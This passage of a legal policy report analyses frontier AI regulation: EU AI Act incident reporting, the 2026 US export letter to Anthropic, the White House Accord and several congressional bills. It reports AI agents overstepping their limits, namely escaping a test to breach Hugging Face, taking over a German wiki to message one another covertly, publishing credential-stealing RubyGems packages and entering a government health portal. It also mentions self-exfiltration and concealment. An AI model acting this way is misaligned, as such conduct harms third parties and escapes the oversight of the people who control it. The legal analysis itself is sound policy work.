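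1. a death or serious harm to someone's health;
2. serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
3. a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
4. serious harm to property or the environment.

Applied literally, this would probably exclude the Hugging Face breach. Nobody was hurt, the company does not count as critical infrastructure under EU law, and LawAI finds no sign of a sufficiently serious breach of fundamental rights. "Property" here seems to mean physical objects, and the agents did not damage any.

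The Commission has tried to close the gap with guidelines that treat serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model or its infrastructure as serious incidents, and the Code sets a deadline for reporting them.

| What the model's involvement led to, directly or indirectly | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
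| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights rules | 15 days |

The period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report.

A breach "related to the model" does not clearly include an attack *by* the model. LawAI argues that it does, because one of the Commission's examples is self-exfiltration, in which the model is the attacker and copies its own weights out of secure storage. The argument is persuasive, and it fits the purpose of reporting, which is to tell the regulator about systemic risks. But neither the guidelines nor the Code binds a court.

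Companies must report more detail than in California, where a short summary is enough. The first report must describe the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and the company's response. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report analysing the causes within 60 days after that. It must keep its records for at least five years, a duty that LaRoche found missing from American state laws. Signatories must also consider near misses in their own risk assessments, but the Code does not require a separate report for each one.

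### Models that never reach the market

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains. The prototype behind most of the Hugging Face breach was such a model.

The research exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and lawyers disagree about what this means when a model escapes from a closed test. OpenAI could argue that it never planned a real-world test. The Commission could answer that a test is no longer confined to the laboratory once it reaches other companies' servers, even if this was unplanned.

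The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model also counts as being on the market if its developer builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service. The exception for purely internal processes does not apply to models with systemic risk, so a developer that used an unreleased frontier model to write its own code might be covered. The rule would be harder to apply to a prototype that had only been tested.

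The Hugging Face breach had a simpler connection to the market because it involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on July 9, while the incident was under way. A model's indirect contribution can trigger the duty to report, so LawAI reasons that Sol brought the whole incident within the Act, including the prototype's role. Some lawyers go further and argue that a model intended for the EU market must comply from the start of its development, though enforcement would begin only at launch. The Code partly supports this view, since its commitments cover a model's whole life, including development before release.

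None of these arguments clearly covers an incident involving only prototypes that the developer never means to release. Bloomberg's sources mention another approach, treating the escapes as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would then examine the developer's general precautions rather than a particular missed report. LawAI would prefer to extend the duty to internal models whenever an incident has a substantial effect in the EU, but doubts that the current Act allows this.

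### What OpenAI has reported

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, although the Act's wording may not have required it to. A second case came to light around the start of September. Researchers found that in the spring, OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, producing about 18,000 posts. OpenAI confirmed the incident on September 5 and called it a case of misalignment, meaning the agents had acted in ways the company did not intend. According to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, Reuters had established that OpenAI's leaders knew about the incident weeks before the company said anything publicly.

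The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report on the wiki but would not say when. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the company met the standard of "without undue delay", or which deadline applied. The five-day limit would apply if the takeover was a serious cybersecurity breach, but posting on an abandoned wiki may not be one. The 15-day limit applies to serious harm, and nobody has shown that the agents stole or damaged anything.

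Two other incidents are less reassuring. In May, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI found that OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office. The company has not said whether it reported that its agents accessed an Australian government health portal in June.

OpenAI does not seem to have chosen which events to report by how serious they were. It reported a case with no demonstrated harm and left out one that involved attempted theft. The dates do not explain the difference, since both happened in the spring, when the duty to report was already in force. LawAI suggests that legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. The AI Office's knowledge depended partly on what one company chose to report. Outside researchers discovered the wiki activity, which OpenAI's own monitoring had missed.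 Better drafting cannot solve this problem, because a company cannot report what it has not noticed, but a regulator can ask why the monitoring failed.

### Whether a broad definition protects more people

The EU's definition of systemic risk lets the Commission ask about risks that a casualty threshold would exclude. Agents that escape a test or secretly coordinate on a wiki raise the risk of loss of control, one of the Code's four named risks. The AI Office can demand a developer's risk assessment for such behaviour without first identifying a victim or estimating the damage. It can also examine political manipulation, which OpenAI has removed from its framework.

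The same breadth makes penalties harder to defend. To fine a company for failing to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission would have to show that the risk was specific to advanced models, that its impact was significant and that the company's measures fell short. Lawyers can dispute whether each of these conditions was met, and no court has yet interpreted them. A threshold such as 50 casualties is arbitrary, but it gives both sides a definite standard to argue from.

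A broad list of risks may also lead to little scrutiny. When enforcement began, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* listed threats to fundamental rights alongside the Code's four named risks, but the Code does not require companies to assess these threats in every case. A company that examines its model and finds no systemic risk to privacy or equality does not have to set risk tiers for them, and a team of about 40 people is unlikely to challenge many such findings while it is investigating cyberattacks.

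On balance, the broad definition of systemic risk seems to make the law more protective, because it mostly triggers duties to investigate and explain, which a company can fulfill without knowing exactly where the category ends. The narrow definition of a serious incident is a bigger problem. A model's behavior can show that its developer is losing control of it, which is plainly a systemic risk, without causing anything the Act clearly counts as a serious incident. LawAI proposes that the AI Office amend its guidelines to cover loss of control, manipulation and near misses that reveal a material increase in risk. The office could do this without new legislation, but a developer fined for failing to file a report could still argue in court that the Act's own definition did not require one.

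## US executive action in 2026: control over releases without a statutory definition of risk

In June 2026, Anthropic took two of the world's most advanced models offline in a single evening in response to a letter from the US government. This was about seven weeks before the European Commission gained its enforcement powers. No federal statute defines severe AI risk or gives an agency the job of approving frontier models. The Trump administration instead relied on an executive order, an export-control letter and a private request, and in September it added a voluntary agreement with six companies.

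### The June order

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days from June 2 to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses this process to decide which models are "covered frontier models". The order also required officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access to it before release, and help choose the "trusted partners" that receive it early.

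The order's access period covers up to 30 days before a model's release to trusted partners, though many summaries describe it as up to 30 days before public release. A developer that planned to give its partners a month with a model might therefore open it to the government two months before the public launch.

President Biden's 2023 order used the Defense Production Act to compel reports from developers. Trump's order names no such statute and places no duty on developers. Its section on frontier models says that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. Another clause bars anyone from using the order to claim rights against the government in court. The order refers to "new national security considerations" but makes no finding about any particular model. Its threshold concerns only hacking, so a model would not qualify for being able to help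 someone make a biological weapon.

Officials finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. Open-weight models are exempt. During the government's review, a company must limit its own employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and log who uses it. Officials from several agencies take part, with no single office in charge.

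They also encouraged companies to submit models close to release instead of early versions. That would leave out systems never meant for release, like the OpenAI prototype that had broken into Hugging Face a few weeks earlier.

### The letter to Anthropic

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. According to teiss, a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable beforehand and approved its release.

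Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The rule applied worldwide and included Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to NewsTimes (2026). The law firm Spencer Fane, which represented a company that sued over the letter, writes in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

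On June 26, Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos again. He withdrew the controls on June 30, and Fable returned to users worldwide the next day.

### Whether access to a model is an export

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it needs a licence for particular exports. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly about semiconductor exports to China, according to Just Security. This letter cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

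Both powers cover exports, and using a chatbot is probably not an export, since the user receives answers but never the model's weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote access to software is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to let Commerce regulate remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

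Commerce's best argument for treating access as an export is probably distillation, in which a foreign laboratory trains its own model on another model's answers. Access may therefore give away part of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because engineers can also, with effort, work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet showing that program to a foreign national in the United States does not count as an export.

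The regulation concerns military intelligence in listed countries, but the ban in Lutnick's letter covered every foreign national, including civilians from countries not on the list. It did not cover American citizens, who could misuse a hacking tool just as easily. The letter led to a complete shutdown only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals. A developer that verified identities could have kept serving Americans.

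No court has settled these questions. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 and dropped the case after access returned.

### What the government said about the danger

The government did not publish the letter or a finding of risk, but copies of the letter reached the press. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Lutnick warned of an "unacceptable risk" of diversion to foreign military intelligence. He repeated the legal test without giving evidence that the models met it. In a statement that evening, which the blogger Willison (2026) reproduces, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

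Most of what is known about the trigger comes from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to older and weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Many found the same flaws, and every model tested could produce the exploit.

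Based on these results, the bypass added almost no risk. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but others could repeat the test with models already on the market. Mayer Brown observes that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government's finding some basis in the public record. Those reported abilities are a good reason to worry about Mythos, and Fable was the same model with filters. An official could reasonably have feared that one small gap in the filters would lead to larger ones.

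This fear would justify urgent testing, but it less clearly justified withdrawing Fable before the testing was done. Anthropic reports that government researchers later examined the original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The improved version adds a filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests.

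### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 on June 26. At the government's request, it gave the model to about 20 organisations instead. Steptoe, a law firm, notes that the list was not public and that nobody could apply to join it. OpenAI cited no order or statute behind the request, and the government published no finding about the model. OpenAI wrote that such a process should not "become the long-term default".

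OpenAI probably had reasons to cooperate besides the letter to Anthropic. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites a source who said OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline. But after June 12, any developer had to consider what might happen if it refused.

The administration cleared the model for broad release on July 8, and OpenAI released it the next day, as the Hugging Face breach was beginning. Officials had spent weeks controlling which customers could use the model, but there is no public sign that they had examined how OpenAI was testing it.

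### Whether this amounts to licensing

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in the legal publication Lawfare, describes the result as a de facto licensing system. Conner notes that the public still does not know which models the framework covers, who may see it, or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

Conner argues at greater length in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that no single step creates a licensing system, but together the steps let the government set the standard a model must meet, choose who gets early access and decide when the public may have it. The framework is "voluntary" in name only, because every developer has seen what the government can do with export controls.

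The administration rejects this description. In a social media post quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, the White House denied that it was overseeing AI models and called such oversight "government overreach". David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, presented the action against Anthropic as temporary. He wrote that the hope was for the company to fix the problem and for Fable to return to general release (InfoQ, 2026).

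The administration's position is formally consistent. The order's disclaimer limits only its own section on frontier models, and a later clause preserves agencies' existing powers, so Commerce could demand an export licence without contradicting the order. But a company deciding whether to launch a model cares more about whether officials can stop the launch than about which document gives them that power.

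"De facto licensing" fairly describes what happened in June and July to closed models from the leading American developers, but not the whole industry, since open-weight developers need no approval. Commerce also does not appear to have used the same power against a model since then. Conner goes too far in suggesting that the government punishes companies for refusing its requests. If the Reuters source is right, Anthropic had cooperated and received approval, then lost it within three days. Under an ordinary licence, the company would at least have known what it had to do to keep its approval.

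### What the government gained and what it gave up

The clearest advantage of executive action was speed. Lutnick needed only one letter, whereas California's Attorney General would have needed a judge to stop a release under SB 1047, and the EU's procedure normally starts with a written request for information. Neither the EU AI Act nor any state law has so far taken a frontier model off the market. The NSA also has information about foreign hackers and secret vulnerabilities that a state disaster agency lacks, and it can revise a classified test as soon as models improve.

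The pressure also led Anthropic to promise the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, quick warnings about serious bypasses, and computing power for official testing.

The main drawback of controlling releases without a statutory definition of risk is that developers cannot know the rules in advance. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that the government may review models before release, but distinguishes a process with published thresholds and time limits from one that depends on relationships. Export rules have long combined openness with secrecy. For encryption, the government published the key length at which controls applied but kept its assessment methods classified.

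The Next Web explains a serious argument for secrecy that the administration has not made publicly. A published framework could show adversaries what the government checks and what it misses. The usual reply, which is right, is that officials can publish the threshold without the test. But this would help developers less than it did with encryption, because anyone can check the length of a key, while a company can only guess how its model would score on a hacking test it has never seen. Developers would still learn which abilities matter, how long a review can last and who makes the decision.

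Companies also have little chance to appeal. The order creates no enforceable rights. A company can challenge an export letter in court, but Commerce withdrew this one after 18 days, before a judge ruled on it. A short shutdown can therefore seriously harm a developer and end before a court reviews it.

Equal treatment is just as hard to verify. Commerce restricted Anthropic's models over an ability that Anthropic says its competitors' models shared. The company had also been in a legal fight with the Department of Defense since February. Dean Ball, who once worked in the Trump administration, could not tell whether the letter was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. The evidence fits either explanation, and a published reason would have helped to distinguish them. Conner warns that officials could give one political party early access to a powerful model and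 deny it to the other. He offers no evidence that this has happened, but with a secret list of partners, the public might never find out.

In September, a coalition letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) urged President Trump to release the framework. He had not done so by mid-October, when Conner's Lawfare article appeared. Anthropic does not object to government involvement in releases, but it wants the rules written into regulation and applied equally to every frontier developer.

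### The White House Accord

The administration next asked companies to supervise themselves. On September 29, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

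The text fits on one page. It commits each company to four layers of control, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
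3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the process and receives the auditors' reports.

The Accord has no compute threshold and applies during training, so it covers prototypes and frontier models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, both of which SB 53 largely misses. The promise about breaking into other systems is clearly a response to incidents like the Hugging Face breach. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text specifies neither a common auditor nor a single testing method. The companies will meet regularly to develop standards, so they will help decide what their own auditors look for.

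The first deadlines came out of a December 3 meeting between officials and the signatories, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026. Each must also announce by then how it will put in place controls on alignment and unexpected access to other systems. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have a board committee meet by that date to review their compliance.

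These milestones are modest. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, and the White House announced neither a date for a first audit nor a requirement to publish the results. Still, the companies would have auditors a year before Illinois's audit duty begins.

The Accord provides no penalty for a company that misses a deadline. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The text says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but does not commit anyone to doing so. The government could still use export controls, but only if foreign access posed a risk, not simply because a company broke its promise.

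State law offers a more likely route. A company that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor could face a deception claim like the one California has brought against OpenAI. If a large developer wrote the Accord's commitments into its safety framework, which the Accord does not require, California could enforce them under SB 53, at least for models above the compute threshold.

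## Bills in Congress: from reporting duties to a ban on superintelligence

Members of Congress had proposed binding rules for frontier AI before the White House Accord, and stricter ones in the same month. None had become law by December 5, 2026. The three main bills differ in when the government could act: when a model creates a risk of mass casualties, after something has gone wrong, or as soon as a model shows an ability that could lead to something worse.

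| Bill | What it treats as the danger | Who enforces it | Heaviest penalties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | A foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Department of Commerce and attorneys general | $10 million a day; 10 years in prison | In House committees |
| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident such as loss of control, or unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or costs $100 million | Department of Homeland Security | $20 million a day | Introduced in the House in July |
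| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence, or any trait that could lead to it | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | 20 years in prison; a "corporate death penalty" | Introduced in September |

All three bills will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless it passes them first. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to speed up AI oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. No floor vote appears to have followed.

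### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, just after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three tiers of duties:

- **Frontier developers** have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents.
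- **Large frontier developers** also had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months. They must register, publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an auditor every year.
- **Very large frontier developers** passed $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending over the same period. They also need continuous assessment by a licensed verifier.

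Under this test, a laboratory with $60 million in revenue and $3 billion in spending over three years would be a large developer. It would not have the heavier duties in the state laws, which start at $500 million in annual revenue. A laboratory with no revenue would have only the basic duties, however much it spent.

The Department of Commerce could raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it. The department would need to lower it if most new models resemble Anthropic's 2026 models, most of which used fewer than 10^26 operations.

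The bill copies most of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk but adds cyber weapons to the weapons a model might help someone build. It therefore covers a model that coaches a hacker through shutting down a power grid, which SB 53 probably does not. The bill also replaces "expert-level" assistance with assistance that is "not publicly available". A developer could argue that its model's help is publicly available because a competitor's chatbot gives the same help. The bill's exclusion for public information, copied from SB 53, does not count information from other AI models as public, but the weapons clause has no such wording.

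The definition of a critical safety incident departs further from state law. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control both count even if nobody is hurt, and developers have 72 hours to report them. The Hugging Face breach would almost certainly have qualified if the models were above the compute threshold. The bill does not define "loss of control". Unless Commerce requires more, a report needs only the date, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The bill does not give Commerce the power to subpoena further information.

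### What auditors and verifiers would check

State laws let each company decide how much to promise in its framework. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements. An auditor would then check each year whether the company follows its framework, with access to staff and systems as well as documents. The Illinois law does not clearly give auditors that access.

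Verifiers would instead judge whether a very large developer's safeguards are adequate, including for models it uses only internally, and report at least every six months. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, considers the bill the most promising proposal so far, partly because it licenses experts instead of fixing technical standards in law. Developers would still choose their own verifiers, but a verifier could lose its licence if a model it had assessed turned out to be poorly protected, unless it had recommended adequate fixes that the developer had not made.

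Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $20 billion a year and has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills a million people. The expected loss is 100 lives a year, or $1 billion at $10 million a life, so the model passes. It would pass even if its developer had refused to spend $20 million a year on filters that would halve the risk. A court applying a duty of reasonable care would probably compare that $20 million with the $500 million reduction in expected loss and call the refusal careless. The bill allows more risk the more useful a model is, and the most useful models are often also the most capable.

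A developer must tell its verifier how it has responded, or will respond, to each assessment. It can be fined for not answering or for misleading officials, but the bill does not clearly require it to make the recommended changes. The maximum fine is usually $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a developer that breaks a framework for 30 days could be fined $30 million.

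### Emergency orders

If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and need only a preliminary determination. A final order would need a written finding with reasons and would last 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding.

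A developer would have more protection than Anthropic had in June. The order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary would have to present the evidence and justify the decision at a hearing. But courts could not review a provisional order until a final one was issued, except on constitutional grounds. A shutdown as short as Anthropic's could therefore end, as that one did, before a judge examined it.

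The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is only a chance of disaster, so a model that poses one today arguably meets this definition even if no attack is under way. Read literally, the clause could let the Secretary suspend many models that companies already rate as High, though a court might give more weight to the word "imminent".

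This procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It might not have prevented the letter to Anthropic, because Commerce cited a different risk, diversion to foreign military intelligence.

### Which state laws would survive

Federal law can displace state law on the same subject, which is called preemption. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of laws the clause targets. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) finds that an earlier discussion draft, from June, could have displaced the same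 three laws and several others.

The word "new" could lead to a lawsuit. California could argue that SB 53's duties are not new because they took effect before any federal act. Developers would answer, probably successfully, that the clause bars states from enforcing such laws as well as adopting them, and that the sponsors named SB 53.

General laws that do not target AI developers would survive, so California could probably continue its suit against OpenAI. SB 53's whistleblower rules might survive too, since retaliation is outside the three areas. The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower protection of its own, although the June draft did. The clause also does not clearly stop a state from banning the release of an unreasonably dangerous model, as New York nearly did. States could therefore lose their disclosure laws but keep the power to pass something much stricter, unless a court found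 that a ban conflicted with the federal scheme.

Obernolte supports preemption because he thinks companies should not face 50 sets of requirements for one product. The Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* argues, however, that protection from catastrophe would then depend largely on a federal government that may not be up to the task. The bill's timing adds to this concern because preemption would start at once, while developers would have a year to publish a framework and hire an auditor. State attorneys general could sue under the federal act, but their cases would have to wait if the US Attorney General sued over the same violations.

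### A compelled-speech challenge

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech, so a developer that did not want to publish its risk assessments could challenge the FRONTIER Act on that ground. A court would then decide how strictly to review the duty to publish. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision, governments have wide freedom to make businesses disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what they sell. For other disclosures, the government usually has to show that the rule is carefully tailored to an important interest.

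A model's release date and test results look factual, but a company's view of whether its model could contribute to 50 deaths is closer to an opinion on a disputed question. In 2024, the federal appeals court that covers California ruled for X against a state law that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech. The same court found that California probably could not make companies assess how their services might expose children to harmful content, even though those assessments were confidential. A requirement to report to Commerce would therefore not be automatically safe from legal challenge just because the reports were confidential.

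The government could answer that those laws required companies to give opinions about other people's speech, while the FRONTIER Act requires them to report what a product can do. The government also has a stronger interest in preventing mass deaths, and the bill lets companies redact sensitive details. This argument works better for test results than for open-ended judgements about risk. A court might strike down some publication duties but leave the emergency orders in place, since they regulate conduct.

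The bill does not specify what should happen to preemption in that case. When Congress is silent, courts usually remove the invalid part of a law and keep the rest, so the ban on state rules could remain in force without the federal duties that justified it. An ordinary severability clause would not prevent this, because it is an instruction to courts to save whatever they can. Congress would have to provide that preemption ends in any area where a court strikes down the federal duties.

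The damage would be smaller than it first appears, because the First Amendment binds states too, and the same ruling would threaten SB 53. But states would lose the chance to write a narrower disclosure law that satisfied the court. They could cite *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), in which the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot simply order states not to legislate. Developers would reply that the Court still allows Congress to free private companies from state rules, as Congress did for airlines.

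### The AI Kill Switch Act and a duty of care

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a narrower bill on July 23. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers companies that offer access to AI systems built with more than $100 million of computing power and earn at least $500 million a year from them. These companies would have to be able to stop a system, cut off its users and suspend suspicious accounts. Unlike SB 1047's shutdown duty, the requirement probably would not apply to a company that only publishes model weights for others to download.

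The bill assumes that a developer controls every copy that matters. This is reasonable for a chatbot on the company's own servers, but not for a model that has been stolen or has copied itself elsewhere. The bill also assumes that the developer can catch a model that hides its actions. Such concealment counts as an incident, but the 15-day reporting period starts only when the company learns of it.

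*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, describes a power to shut down systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is more limited, because Homeland Security must first determine that an incident has occurred. But it would let the department issue subpoenas and conduct on-site inspections, which Commerce could not do under the FRONTIER Act.

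Lieu argued in August that models' unauthorised hacking made the bill urgent (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Yet the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", so it may not cover the Hugging Face breach, which began as a structured test. Officials could argue that the exclusion does not apply because red-teaming must take place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could reasonably argue that the exclusion does apply. If Congress passed both bills unchanged, the FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause could also block some of Homeland Security's orders.

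In the Senate, Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, has proposed a duty of care that would require AI developers to prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm to users. Congress has not enacted it. Like SB 1047, the proposal assumes that developers can foresee how a model will cause harm. It could cover injuries far below any casualty threshold, such as damage to one person's mental health. But a duty owed to users is poorly suited to catastrophic risk, because the victims of a biological attack may never have used the model.

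### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On September 23, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the strictest bill, which would permanently ban artificial superintelligence. Their press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity.

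Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sets a lower bar by including AI that only matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, as current models arguably do. The press release's definition does not specify whether "human" means an ordinary person or the best expert in each field, and a model could meet the first standard years before the second.

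The bill would also pause the development of the most advanced AI until a new cabinet department had written safety rules. After that, such systems would need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. The day before its introduction, President Trump told the United Nations that his government would "only encourage superintelligence".

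The most disputed part of the bill is its ban on "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that the bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows even one. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another concerns getting around restrictions to hack into computers.

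Reason objects that this would outlaw systems already in use, and the wording supports the objection. The sponsors' press release says that current models can hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI". Even if "automate" covers only AI that does the whole research process without people, "greatly accelerate" would still apply to current systems. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as in an earlier period, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI use in research. Anthropic's top threshold for automated research is also a doubling of the pace, though measured against an older baseline.

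Supporters reply that a ban on superintelligence must take effect before anyone builds it, because people might be unable to control or destroy it afterwards. Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves without human input, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He also said the bill would "immediately halt" AI's capacity to develop new AI, so it is meant to cover some present systems.

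This is a good argument for acting early, but not for wording this broad. A model that writes excellent software can probably also speed up AI research and find security flaws, so a developer may be unable to remove the banned trait without losing the useful skill. The ban on possession could apply to anyone with a copy of a capable open-weight model. Reason adds that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, which makes an unclear boundary riskier for people close to it.

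In November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" limited to recursive self-improvement, which might attract Republican votes in the next Congress. The September bill uses that term once without defining it, so the new bill's drafters would need their own definition. They would have to decide how much AI research an AI may do before the law treats it as improving itself, and then find a way to measure that inside companies that already use AI for that research.

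## How the cases compare, and the arguments over whether enforcement can work

The laws and bills differ most in the harm they name and in the price of breaking them.

| Law or bill | Harm threshold | Which developers or models | Main duty | Who checks | Maximum sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed) | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | Take reasonable care; hold back models that pose an unreasonable risk | Yearly auditor; Attorney General | 10% of training compute cost, then 30%; damages |
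| SB 53 (California) | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Over 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow own framework; report incidents | No routine check; Attorney General can sue | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York, final text) | As SB 53 | As SB 53 | As SB 53, and file a disclosure statement | Office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million |
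| SB 315 (Illinois) | As SB 53 | As SB 53 | As SB 53, and hire an auditor from 2028 | Yearly auditor; Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | "Significant impact", with no figure | Over 10^25 operations, or designated by the Commission | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; withdrawal from the market |
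| FRONTIER Act (US bill) | As SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations; heavier duties by revenue and spending | Follow a framework that meets federal minimums | Auditors, licensed verifiers and the Department of Commerce | $10 million a day; 10 years in prison |
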